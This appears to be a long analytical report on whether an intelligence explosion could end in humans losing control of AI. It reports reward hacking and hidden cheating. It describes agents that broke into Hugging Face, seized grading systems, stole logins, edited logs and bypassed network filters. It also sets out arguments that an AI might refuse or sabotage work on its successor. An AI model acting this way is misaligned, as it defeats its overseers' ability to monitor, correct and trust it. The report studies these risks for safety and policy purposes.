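Developers give a model many tasks, grade the results automatically and reinforce whatever behaviour scored well. If a task has a loophole, cheating can score higher than honest work. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compares a model that cheats to a pupil who gets hold of the answers to a test instead of learning the material. Developers can penalise only the cheating they notice, so well-hidden cheating is still rewarded. A model may therefore learn either to be honest or to hide its cheating better. Christiano says that models sometimes learn to hide it.

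Evans describes a similar dilemma in his slides for the Hinton Lectures. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for bad intentions. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write only that and conceal the rest. If they reward only the answers, the reasoning may drift into strange wording that is harder to read.

Christiano also argues that a system that seeks high scores benefits when nobody can interfere with those scores. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his warning that future systems might come to see people as their biggest obstacle. They would then prefer people to be distracted or to rely on manipulated information. This is another example of instrumental convergence, but here the goal is high scores, which developers are known to reinforce.

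The weak point is the assumption that a system rewarded for scores comes to value scores. The AI in the chest experiment was rewarded for opening chests but learned to collect keys. Salib also notes that developers discard models that openly exploit their reward early in training, which selects against valuing scores in particular. A model could learn to cheat on a certain kind of test without valuing scores anywhere else.

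Christiano does not think the problem is hopeless. In a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he says that better graders and fewer loopholes will help for the next few generations of models. He does not give any single current method better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. These odds are his own judgement, and they do not rule out that several methods would work better together.

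### The attack on Hugging Face

Christiano's main example is the incident of July 2026. According to El Diario de Sonora, he told his audience that OpenAI's agents had found that cheating was the fastest way to complete the tasks in a test, but that they would lose marks if the evaluators caught them. They then went onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. Within a week they had in effect taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and begun to give themselves high scores. Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, adds that AI systems have recently stolen login details and edited their own logs to hide what they had done.

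METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation in August, with Cotra as one of its three authors (Patel, 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*). METR reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. It found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

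The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can act without authorisation, cooperate in large numbers and harm an outside organisation without being told to. It also fits Christiano's account of training, because the agents went to great lengths for a score that had no value outside the test. However, the test measured hacking skill, so the agents were already looking for ways to break into computers. An agent that broke into another company while doing someone's accounts would be stronger evidence of a general tendency.

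According to the summary of Christiano's lectures, the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano told BetaKit, in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, that this and similar events had caused "very small-scale harms". He fears that the same kind of failure could do irreversible harm in very powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks.

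Whether greater ability would lead an agent that seeks high scores to attempt a takeover depends on how long its goal lasts. An agent that cares about its score on one test has little reason to run the world after the test is over, which is Grace's case of a goal that concerns only the near future. An agent that wants its score to stay high, or that expects to face many more tests, has a lasting reason to keep people away from the grading. METR's finding on motive does not settle which description fits these agents. This fits the prediction in Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* that there would be warning signs but that they could easily be confusing and ambiguous.

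Later experiments suggest that the habit of cheating is narrower than the insecure-code result implied. Astral Codex Ten describes work by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find. In a simulation of the July incident, this model chose to hack. On tasks that did not involve hacking, tests or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it they would grade the result and making the grader clearly visible.

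The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* describes a related experiment by Apollo, a research group. Apollo told models what the grader, the user, OpenAI or European law favoured, and then reversed that information. The models changed their behaviour to suit the grader, but not the user, OpenAI or the law.

Both results are reassuring about everyday use but less so about an intelligence explosion. AI R&D is full of benchmarks and training scores, so a model that cheats only on graded tasks would cheat in the work that produces its successors. Controlling the grader may not be a reliable way to control such a model, since the agents took control of the grading themselves in July.

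### Whether an AI would want to build its successor

Salib uses the standard arguments about AI risk to argue that an AI able to improve itself might choose not to. If people should fear a more capable AI with different goals, he says, so should the AI that is about to create it. Good suggested in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and Salib works out the reasons in detail. He treats words such as "fear" as metaphors, since his argument only requires that the system act as if it had reasons.

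Reusing the goal that the developers wrote would not ensure that an AI's successor shares its values. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward, and the successor finds that casting paper clips is faster. The developers now have a better paper-clip maker, but the original AI has a rival that will use up all the metal for casting. Exact copies may not be safe either. If the original values the metal that it bends itself, each copy will value the metal that the copy bends, and they will compete.

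Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor with its own goals. The AI improves itself as far as it can without pausing in three of the six possible orders, those in which it can align a successor before it recognises the risk. Salib thinks these orders are unlikely because solving alignment seems to require understanding the risk first. He thinks the AI will most likely recognise the risk, then become able to improve itself, and only later become able to align a successor. It would wait until then to improve itself, and he predicts that progress would level off for a time near human ability, at least if the decision were left to AI systems.

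The argument requires an AI with stable goals for what happens after it is replaced. If a model's aims change with each instruction or end with the current task, it loses nothing when a successor has different aims. The same is true of Grace's weak pseudo-agents. A system that pursues high scores may even have an incentive to build a better model, if that is the task being graded.

Salib is also writing mainly about AI that improves itself on its own initiative. At AI companies, people decide when to start work on the next model and tell AI systems to help. An AI that objected would have to refuse openly or secretly do bad work. Developers would notice a refusal and could retrain the system or use another. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D tasks, so today's models evidently do such work when told to. This gives Salib's prediction no support, though it does not refute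 his argument, which concerns systems that could improve themselves without people.

An AI that secretly sabotaged the training of its successor would slow the explosion, in line with Salib's prediction, but it would do so by resisting its developers. Salib's argument thus makes step 3 less likely and one form of step 4 more likely. The delay might also end once the AI learned to align its successors, because it would then have a reason to give them its own goals, whatever the developers wanted.

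### Losing control without a hostile AI

People could also lose control even if every AI system did its job. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. Each decision to replace people with AI may be sensible for whoever makes it, since a company that keeps slower human managers loses business to one that replaces them.

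The policy researcher Stephen Casper worries more about a few companies controlling powerful AI than about rogue superintelligence. He told Liron Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI could enfeeble the public. Casper would like to see less alignment research because better alignment makes an AI more obedient to its owner, which does not help everyone else if the owner is the problem.

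Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people could survive and even prosper while permanently losing their influence, but say the loss would be permanent only if people could no longer reverse the delegation. Citizens who no longer work may still vote, own property and change the law, and anyone who predicts gradual disempowerment has to explain why these powers would stop working. Kulveit and colleagues propose a mechanism, but institutions have not yet gone through such a change, so there is little evidence of how quickly they would stop responding to people.

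Piper describes a faster and more deliberate transfer. She writes that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to hand as much AI R&D as possible to AI over the next two years, and that the public does not realise this. People would eventually only read results and AI-written reports and check that the systems were still on task. She quotes Anthropic's statement that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

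Many technical staff, including Jack Clark, think full delegation could become possible in 2027 or, if not then, in 2028 or 2029, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Christiano told BetaKit that people would soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. In a passage that Piper quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

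Piper imagines research in which two years of work takes two weeks. This would be 52 times today's pace, so a committee that met monthly would have more than four years' worth of changes to review at each meeting. The committee could not read the details and would depend on summaries written by the systems it was supposed to check.

Her title overstates her evidence. Delegating research does not take away developers' power to stop it, and OpenAI says that people still set its priorities. The companies' statements do support the claim that human oversight will shrink by design. A manager who can halt a project may see no reason to do so if every report looks good. The arrangement might work with well-aligned AI, whose reports would be accurate, but if the AI has learned to hide its cheating, developers could keep their formal authority and lose the information they need to use it. Delegation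 therefore makes misalignment more dangerous, even though the decision to delegate involves no hostility.

### What an explosion changes

Several of these routes do not depend on an intelligence explosion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not come from one. Gradual disempowerment could take decades, and it requires AI good and cheap enough to replace people, but not superintelligence. A takeover requires systems able to defeat human opposition, which slow progress could also produce eventually. Full delegation of AI R&D is different because it is both the most likely cause of an explosion and a possible way to lose control of one.

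An intelligence explosion would leave less time to learn from mistakes. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects alignment "by default", by analogy with aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aircraft crash, but they find the cause of each accident, correct it and test for others. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* replies with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He learns to behave. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength, but they can infer little from his good behaviour so far about what the copies will do. The story is a fair warning against testing systems only while they are weak. But the Decker in the story already wants to escape, and it is disputed whether training gives AI any such wish.

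Decker's method also depends on how quickly each new model follows the last. Suppose developers need three months to find and repair a serious flaw. If a new generation arrives every year, they can make four repairs before the next generation. If progress is ten times as fast, a generation lasts about five weeks, and the flawed model will have helped to build two more by the time they repair it. AI could also speed up the repairs, and Patel reports that the hope is for AI systems to solve alignment during the explosion. Developers would then have to judge a solution from systems they did not yet know they could trust, which is the difficulty in Good's proviso about docility.

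Judging such a solution becomes harder as AI passes human ability. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that people can often check a less able system's work directly, but have no ground truth when the system is smarter than they are. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in June 2026 that the companies' alignment plans might work. According to Tom Reed's account of the interview, Irving thought there was a lack of compelling evidence on whether the plans would survive the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Slow progress would let developers study that transition in stages, with models only slightly better than themselves, whereas an explosion might leave them only months.

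## Whether people could still intervene

An AI system that resists human control ends that control only if its resistance succeeds. Step 5 of the chain is the claim that people could not stop such systems or take power back from them. This depends partly on whether AI systems could defeat people who were trying to stop them, and partly on whether people would notice the danger and act while they were still stronger. The two are connected during an intelligence explosion, because developers who could easily switch off a system in March might be unable to do so by September.

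### How a faster pace weakens oversight

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous whether or not it leads to a mathematical singularity, because it would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. AI capabilities could advance faster than technical safety research, a company's deliberation about what to do next, and society's ability to understand and respond. Oversight would keep pace if all of these sped up equally, but AI cannot make a board or a parliament decide ten times as fast.

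A simple calculation of the effect on a three-month outside review assumes that, at today's pace, a developer releases one new model a year and that each model improves on the last by the same amount.

| Pace of progress | Time between models | Time left after the review | Time between models if the developer waits for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
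| 5 times | 2.4 months | none | 5.4 months |
| 10 times | 1.2 months | none | 4.2 months |

At today's pace, the reviewers' findings apply to the newest model for three quarters of the year. At twice the pace, they apply for half the year. At five times the pace or more, the next model is out before the reviewers finish. The developer could hold back each successor until the review was complete, but the faster the possible pace, the more this would slow development. Waiting would make the cycle 25% longer at today's pace and three and a half times as long at ten times the pace. AI could help the reviewers, but if it made half of their work ten times as fast, the review would still take about 1.65 months.

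Ord also warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. If a faulty model had helped write the training tasks and graders for later models, developers would have to return to the last model they trusted and redo everything since. If progress were ten times faster than today, finding the fault six months late would mean discarding what would now be five years of progress. For the reasons Salib gives, a system might struggle to pass on its own goals, but damaging a successor's safety training could be easier.

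Another of Ord's reasons is that larger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. Society has that chance now. Axios reported in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, mostly without known real-world harm. Developers could keep the jumps small during an explosion by releasing models more often, but they would have only weeks to learn from each one.

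Finally, Ord expects the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind to widen, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current rate. Governments and competitors with much weaker AI would find it harder to check what the leader's systems were doing or to defend themselves against them. But if rivals were moving just as fast, the leader could still pause for only three months before they caught up.

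In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the scientific and technological advances of 1925 to 2025 arriving within a decade. At that pace, governments would have had about eight months between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test, instead of six and a half years.

People also need time to find out that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That was nine days after the attack began, a delay that did not matter much with those agents but could be serious with systems that improved noticeably every week.

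### How AI systems might prevail

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI might not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. He compares AI systems to a rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as the people on Earth, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Karnofsky thinks people should worry about such a population, and therefore about a similar number of AI systems without bodies. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

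The comparison shows how a program without a body could still hurt people, since people on the other planet could steal money, hire helpers and damage infrastructure from a distance. But it leaves out a major weakness of AI systems. The copies would run in data centres that people own, power and repair, so people could switch them off, which nobody on Earth could do to the other planet. The copies would also have to cooperate against people rather than continue their separate tasks. The July incident showed that hundreds of agents can cooperate in an attack, but not that they would do so for long.

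Christiano discussed strength in his second lecture, on 10 November 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that if the trend since 2018 continued, there could be billions of AI systems within four years. They would surpass the best people in every field, think much faster than people and pursue their goals single-mindedly. He saw no evidence that progress would slow in that time. The introduction to his published lectures lists the advantages he discussed, which were in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

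Christiano illustrated how fast AI abilities can change with a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year before the lecture and around 40% by the time he gave it, Infobae reports. He also said that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, though it also attracts far more money. Over two months he had raised his estimate of the probability that the acceleration would continue, from one half to about two thirds, based on data in which he had low confidence.

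These results support the claim that AI can go from failing at a kind of work to doing much of it before a government has time to respond. They are much weaker evidence about who would win a conflict, because completing a freelancer's job does not require defeating an opponent, and the figure of billions of systems is an extrapolation.

Christiano doubts that people would agree in time to switch the systems off, which would be the obvious defence. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government tried to shut AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing its power. People who relied on AI would also have reason to fear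 losing it while others kept theirs.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, considers a universal off switch for AI agents necessary but hard to build. Unplugging one machine does not stop a program that runs in many places. Russell told ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer* that a working switch would need a cryptographic shutdown code that the system could neither break nor remove by copying itself.

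In *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton doubts that people can keep control of superintelligent systems simply by outthinking them. He also notes that a cyberattacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to stop every attack. This asymmetry can also help people, at least at first. An AI that is still weak enough for its developers to stop has to avoid detection every time it prepares to act against them, and they need to catch it only once.

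People therefore disagree about how much a single failure matters. Christiano thinks humanity might not recover from an incident like the July attack if the model involved were several generations more advanced. Mowshowitz agrees, but calls this a crux that many people probably reject. He also lists ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might stop once it had its reward, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it.

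### Many rivals, tools and institutions

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. The exchange was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few deep insights, and that its AI could then improve itself so fast that everyone else's combined efforts fell behind. Hanson replied that innovation consists mostly of small improvements that come from many groups and spread through trade and copying. Farming and industry both made economies grow much faster, but neither let one small group displace everyone else.

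By 2026, AI development looked more like Hanson's picture in that progress had required thousands of staff and enormous spending on chips, and several companies were competing closely. METR suggested that part of Anthropic's acceleration might have been catching up. This makes it less likely that a team working in secret will take the world by surprise. However, Ord's argument about leads implies that this could change if an intelligence explosion began inside one company.

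Hanson's argument also addresses only part of step 5. If Hanson is right, a single system is less likely to take over, but people could still lose control to many systems together. Competition would protect people if some of the strongest AI remained under human control and could be used against the rest. If every company had the same unsolved alignment problem, more companies would not help much and might make each less willing to stop.

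A different objection is that power depends less on intelligence than the argument assumes. Katja Grace points out that humans owe their success to sharing knowledge, using tools, trusting one another and working through institutions, rather than to the intelligence of individuals. A brilliant person alone in a forest cannot make a computer. An AI that surpasses any individual would therefore not automatically surpass a society, especially one with AI tools of its own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue similarly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can change their surroundings far more because they have better technology. They would therefore concentrate on limiting the power that people give to AI, whatever its intelligence.

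The most concrete part of this objection is that AI systems depend on human workers for chips, electricity and repairs. A system that destroyed the economy in the first month of an intelligence explosion would soon lose its hardware. Building enough robots to replace those workers would require factories and take years, even if AI designed the robots in a week.

But an AI may not have to build its own power if it can use what people have built. A general can command an army without making or firing weapons because other people follow orders. An AI might use existing institutions in the same way if it could pay or deceive people, or if it already ran a company's or an army's software. This is why human allies matter so much in Christiano's account. The objection refutes the idea that intelligence alone is enough, but it does not show that AI would lack access to tools and institutions, since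 companies are now connecting AI systems to both. It also suggests that a takeover would be harder in the first months of an explosion than after years of growing dependence on AI.

According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out, though he thinks AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse. His view concerns only extinction, so a takeover that left most people alive would not contradict it.

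### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 offer some evidence about whether companies can stop. After the July attack, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, halted external tests of hacking ability. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

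On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). A few days later Reuters carried a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

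Developers can therefore still stop their systems, and they sometimes do so even when it sets them back considerably. This is good evidence that step 5 did not hold in 2026. It is weaker evidence about an explosion, because agents had already broken the rules before these pauses and did not try to prevent the pauses. In an explosion, a response a week after the failure might be too late. A company that only shelves a public release can also still use the model in its own research, which is where an explosion would begin.

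The companies have been less willing to slow down together. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed about the need to pace AI development and promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

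Evaluators inside a company can make danger easier to notice, but they don't slow anything down unless someone acts on what they find. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #194* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in early November, the same week that METR reported the doubling of its pace. Geoffrey Irving thinks that fewer than ten people, among them the heads of the companies and a few national leaders, could slow AI development if they agreed to. He said in Reed's interview that none of the companies' chief executives wanted to hear the argument for acting alone. If he is right, the main obstacle for now is that these leaders are unwilling to act, and the technical ability to stop might disappear before they change their minds.

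### Slowing down before or during an explosion

In his third lecture, on 11 November, Christiano argued for slowing down immediately. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said. He thought AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, so developers who waited for clear danger might not have time to develop ways to respond. Tests might not reveal the danger either, because AI systems can already recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour. Gibbs reports that slowing down would mean "not training GPT-7" or other bigger, smarter models, but would not require people to give up AI.

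Theft is another reason Christiano does not want to wait. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Christiano told Patel that leading companies' security is too weak. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that the system, or the methods for building it, would leak. The United States might then decide that further development was unsafe after an adversary had obtained the technology. It would have to choose between continuing anyway and stopping while the adversary went on. Christiano wants companies to pause improvements in algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets.

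Mowshowitz agrees that theft could ruin a pause. He thinks no one can protect a model from a determined state once the model runs on the three largest cloud services, though a company might have some chance with a model it uses only internally. But he thinks people worry too much that rivals would overtake the leading companies through ordinary research during a pause. If so, better security would remove much of the case against pausing.

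A pause would have its own risks. If companies kept buying chips during it, they could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended. That might cause the kind of jump Ord fears, unless the pause also limited computing power or ended in stages. The restrictions Ord mentions that governments or companies might adopt include limits on how much capability can increase each month and compulsory pauses when it reaches agreed levels.

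### What governments have been asked to do

In a paper published on 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues ask governments to act before an explosion begins. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Clark of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI. According to 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, they think that within two years AI could automate most complex AI R&D projects, of the kind that take people months. In one of their scenarios, AI makes a year's worth of progress within weeks. They also warn that a loss of control could, in the most extreme case, lead to human extinction.

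According to Olson, they call an explosion far from certain and name obstacles such as limited computing power, tasks that prove hard to automate, diminishing returns and the time that training runs take. They still argue for acting now because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." This is a reasonable argument for preparing even if the probability is modest, because reporting rules and outside evaluators impose little burden compared with a long halt.

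Chan and colleagues want companies to tell governments how much of their AI R&D is automated, and to report incidents. They also want regulators to place their own staff inside the companies, and a way to reduce or pause AI development at any company that does not meet safety standards. They ask governments to draw up emergency plans for a shock to the labour market or a conflict between states. Reporting would help governments notice an intelligence explosion, and the power to pause would let them respond to it.

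The US government has accepted little of this. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, and had said a few days earlier that the country was not going to put on the brakes (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

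European leaders also have other priorities. They held their first AI summit in Dublin on 13 November, where Hinton was scheduled to tell them about Christiano's short timelines. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that most had come to discuss catching up with the United States and China. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes giving the question to a citizens' assembly independent of governments and AI companies. Such an assembly might be more willing to slow AI down, but it would still need governments or companies to carry out its decisions.

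American voters seem more willing to intervene than their president. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who campaigns for stronger AI rules, cites polling that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November, but Congress would need 290 and 67 votes to override a veto from Trump. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to get that many votes for strong rules at today's level of concern. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and possibly "kill switches". If Congress took a year to pass them, AI could make ten years of progress in that time in the fastest case that Christiano describes.

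## How probable the whole chain is within a few years

The whole chain cannot be more probable than its least probable step. Its probability is the probability of step 1, times the probability of step 2 given step 1, times the probability of step 3 given both, and so on. Because each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the pauses of 2026, for example, are a poor guide to step 5, which concerns a world in which AI has already far surpassed people and either resists their control or has received control from them.

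### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He split the argument for danger into six premises, all with a deadline of 2070.

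| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
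| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. The 5.4% in the fifth row is the closest estimate of a loss of control, because the last premise only concerns whether disempowerment would ruin humanity's long-term prospects.

He gave his lowest probabilities to the third and fifth premises. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, but he expected tests to expose many faults before release and thought that only some systems would have a reason to fake good behaviour. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from disempowering everyone.

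None of Carlsmith's premises requires an intelligence explosion, so his 5% includes slow routes to a takeover. It also covers almost fifty years. For both reasons, it is not an estimate of the six-step chain examined here.

The product is also very sensitive to its factors. Raising all six by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives about 13%, while lowering them all by ten points gives under 2%. Using low and high values he found defensible, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

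In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He must also have become more worried about other premises, or about routes that the premises leave out, because even certainty about the first premise, that powerful AI is coming, would bring the product only to about 8%.

### Long chains and vivid stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such calculations often go wrong, an error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his account, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), people forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or they assume it without changing their minds enough about what comes next. They also overlook other routes to the same result. Finally, they tend to give every stage a middling probability, so a long enough list of stages can make any conclusion look unlikely.

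Yudkowsky's example was an article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's first campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. An even chance at each stage would have given Trump a 1.6% chance of the nomination, which he won. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than forecasters thought, so his chances at the fifth should be well above even.

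Yudkowsky had also criticised one of jefftk's own estimates. jefftk accepts that these errors are real but replies that a careful forecaster can reduce them, and that listing the steps forces people to think about each one. Businesses use the method to predict how many people will complete every stage of becoming a customer, and he says it works much better than guessing the final number. However, a business can check its rates against thousands of customers, which nobody can do for AI takeovers.

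Carlsmith tested his estimate by merging his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. The match is only mildly reassuring because, as he admits, he had become used to thinking in terms of the original premises. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praises the report's reasoning but calls 5% "much too low".

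A forecaster who doesn't break the chain into steps can make the opposite mistake. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises may hide how many things have to happen, and a vivid story makes them especially easy to overlook. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says it is "very easy for me to imagine" a much smarter AI tricking someone into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, answers that the work depends on the right sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing.

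Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, even though it makes the story easier to picture. Xing's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt this particular story, but it gives little reason to doubt a takeover that does not need a virus.

### Several routes to the same outcome

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which all six conditions must hold, with that of Nate Soares, who thinks any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. Having several possible routes raises the total probability of losing control. In a hypothetical example, AI might take over after an intelligence explosion, take over without one, or gain control gradually as people delegate decisions to it. If each route independently has a 10% chance, the chance that none occurs is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves about a 27% chance of losing control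 in at least one way.

The routes are probably not independent, because a reliable method of alignment would make both kinds of takeover much less likely. If all three outcomes occurred in the same worlds, the total probability would be only 10%. Carlsmith accepts that his premises leave out some routes, so multiplying the premises' probabilities gives a lower bound, but he would add only a percentage point or two for the missing routes.

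Listing many routes to disaster can also mislead, as the title of *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Someone who keeps adding scenarios and gives each a few per cent can make almost any disaster look probable, especially if the scenarios overlap.

### Adding the deadline

Step 6 of the chain requires everything to happen within a few years. This deadline lowers the probability of every other step, rather than adding one more factor at the end. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect.

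| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Ever | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does AI R&D | 95% | 70% |
| 2. This speeds up progress | 98% | 90% |
| 3. The speed-up carries AI far past human ability | 90% | 30% |
| 4. AI resists control, or people hand control over | 80% | 50% |
| 5. People cannot regain control | 85% | 50% |
| **All five** | **57%** | **5%** |

A person with these views thinks the chain will more likely than not be completed one day, but gives it only a 5% chance by the end of 2029. Arguments about what AI would eventually do mostly support the middle column. Grace similarly argues that the pressures pushing AI towards pursuing goals have finite strength, and that unless someone measures that strength, nobody can tell whether they will cause a disaster "within a particular time".

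Correlation between the steps also changes the result. Suppose, in another invented example, that alignment is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, steps 4 and 5 each have a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 50% chance. The chance that both happen is 41% (half of 81% plus half of 1%), compared with 25% if the steps were independent. If step 4 happens, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of step 5 rises from 50% to 82%. Putting 82% in the last column of the table raises the total from 5% to 8%.

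Correlation can also lower the total. An early, clumsy attempt by AI systems to escape control might frighten governments into closing the largest data centres. If step 4 usually happened this way, the chance of step 5 might be only 20%, and the total would fall to about 2%.

### What the published estimates measure

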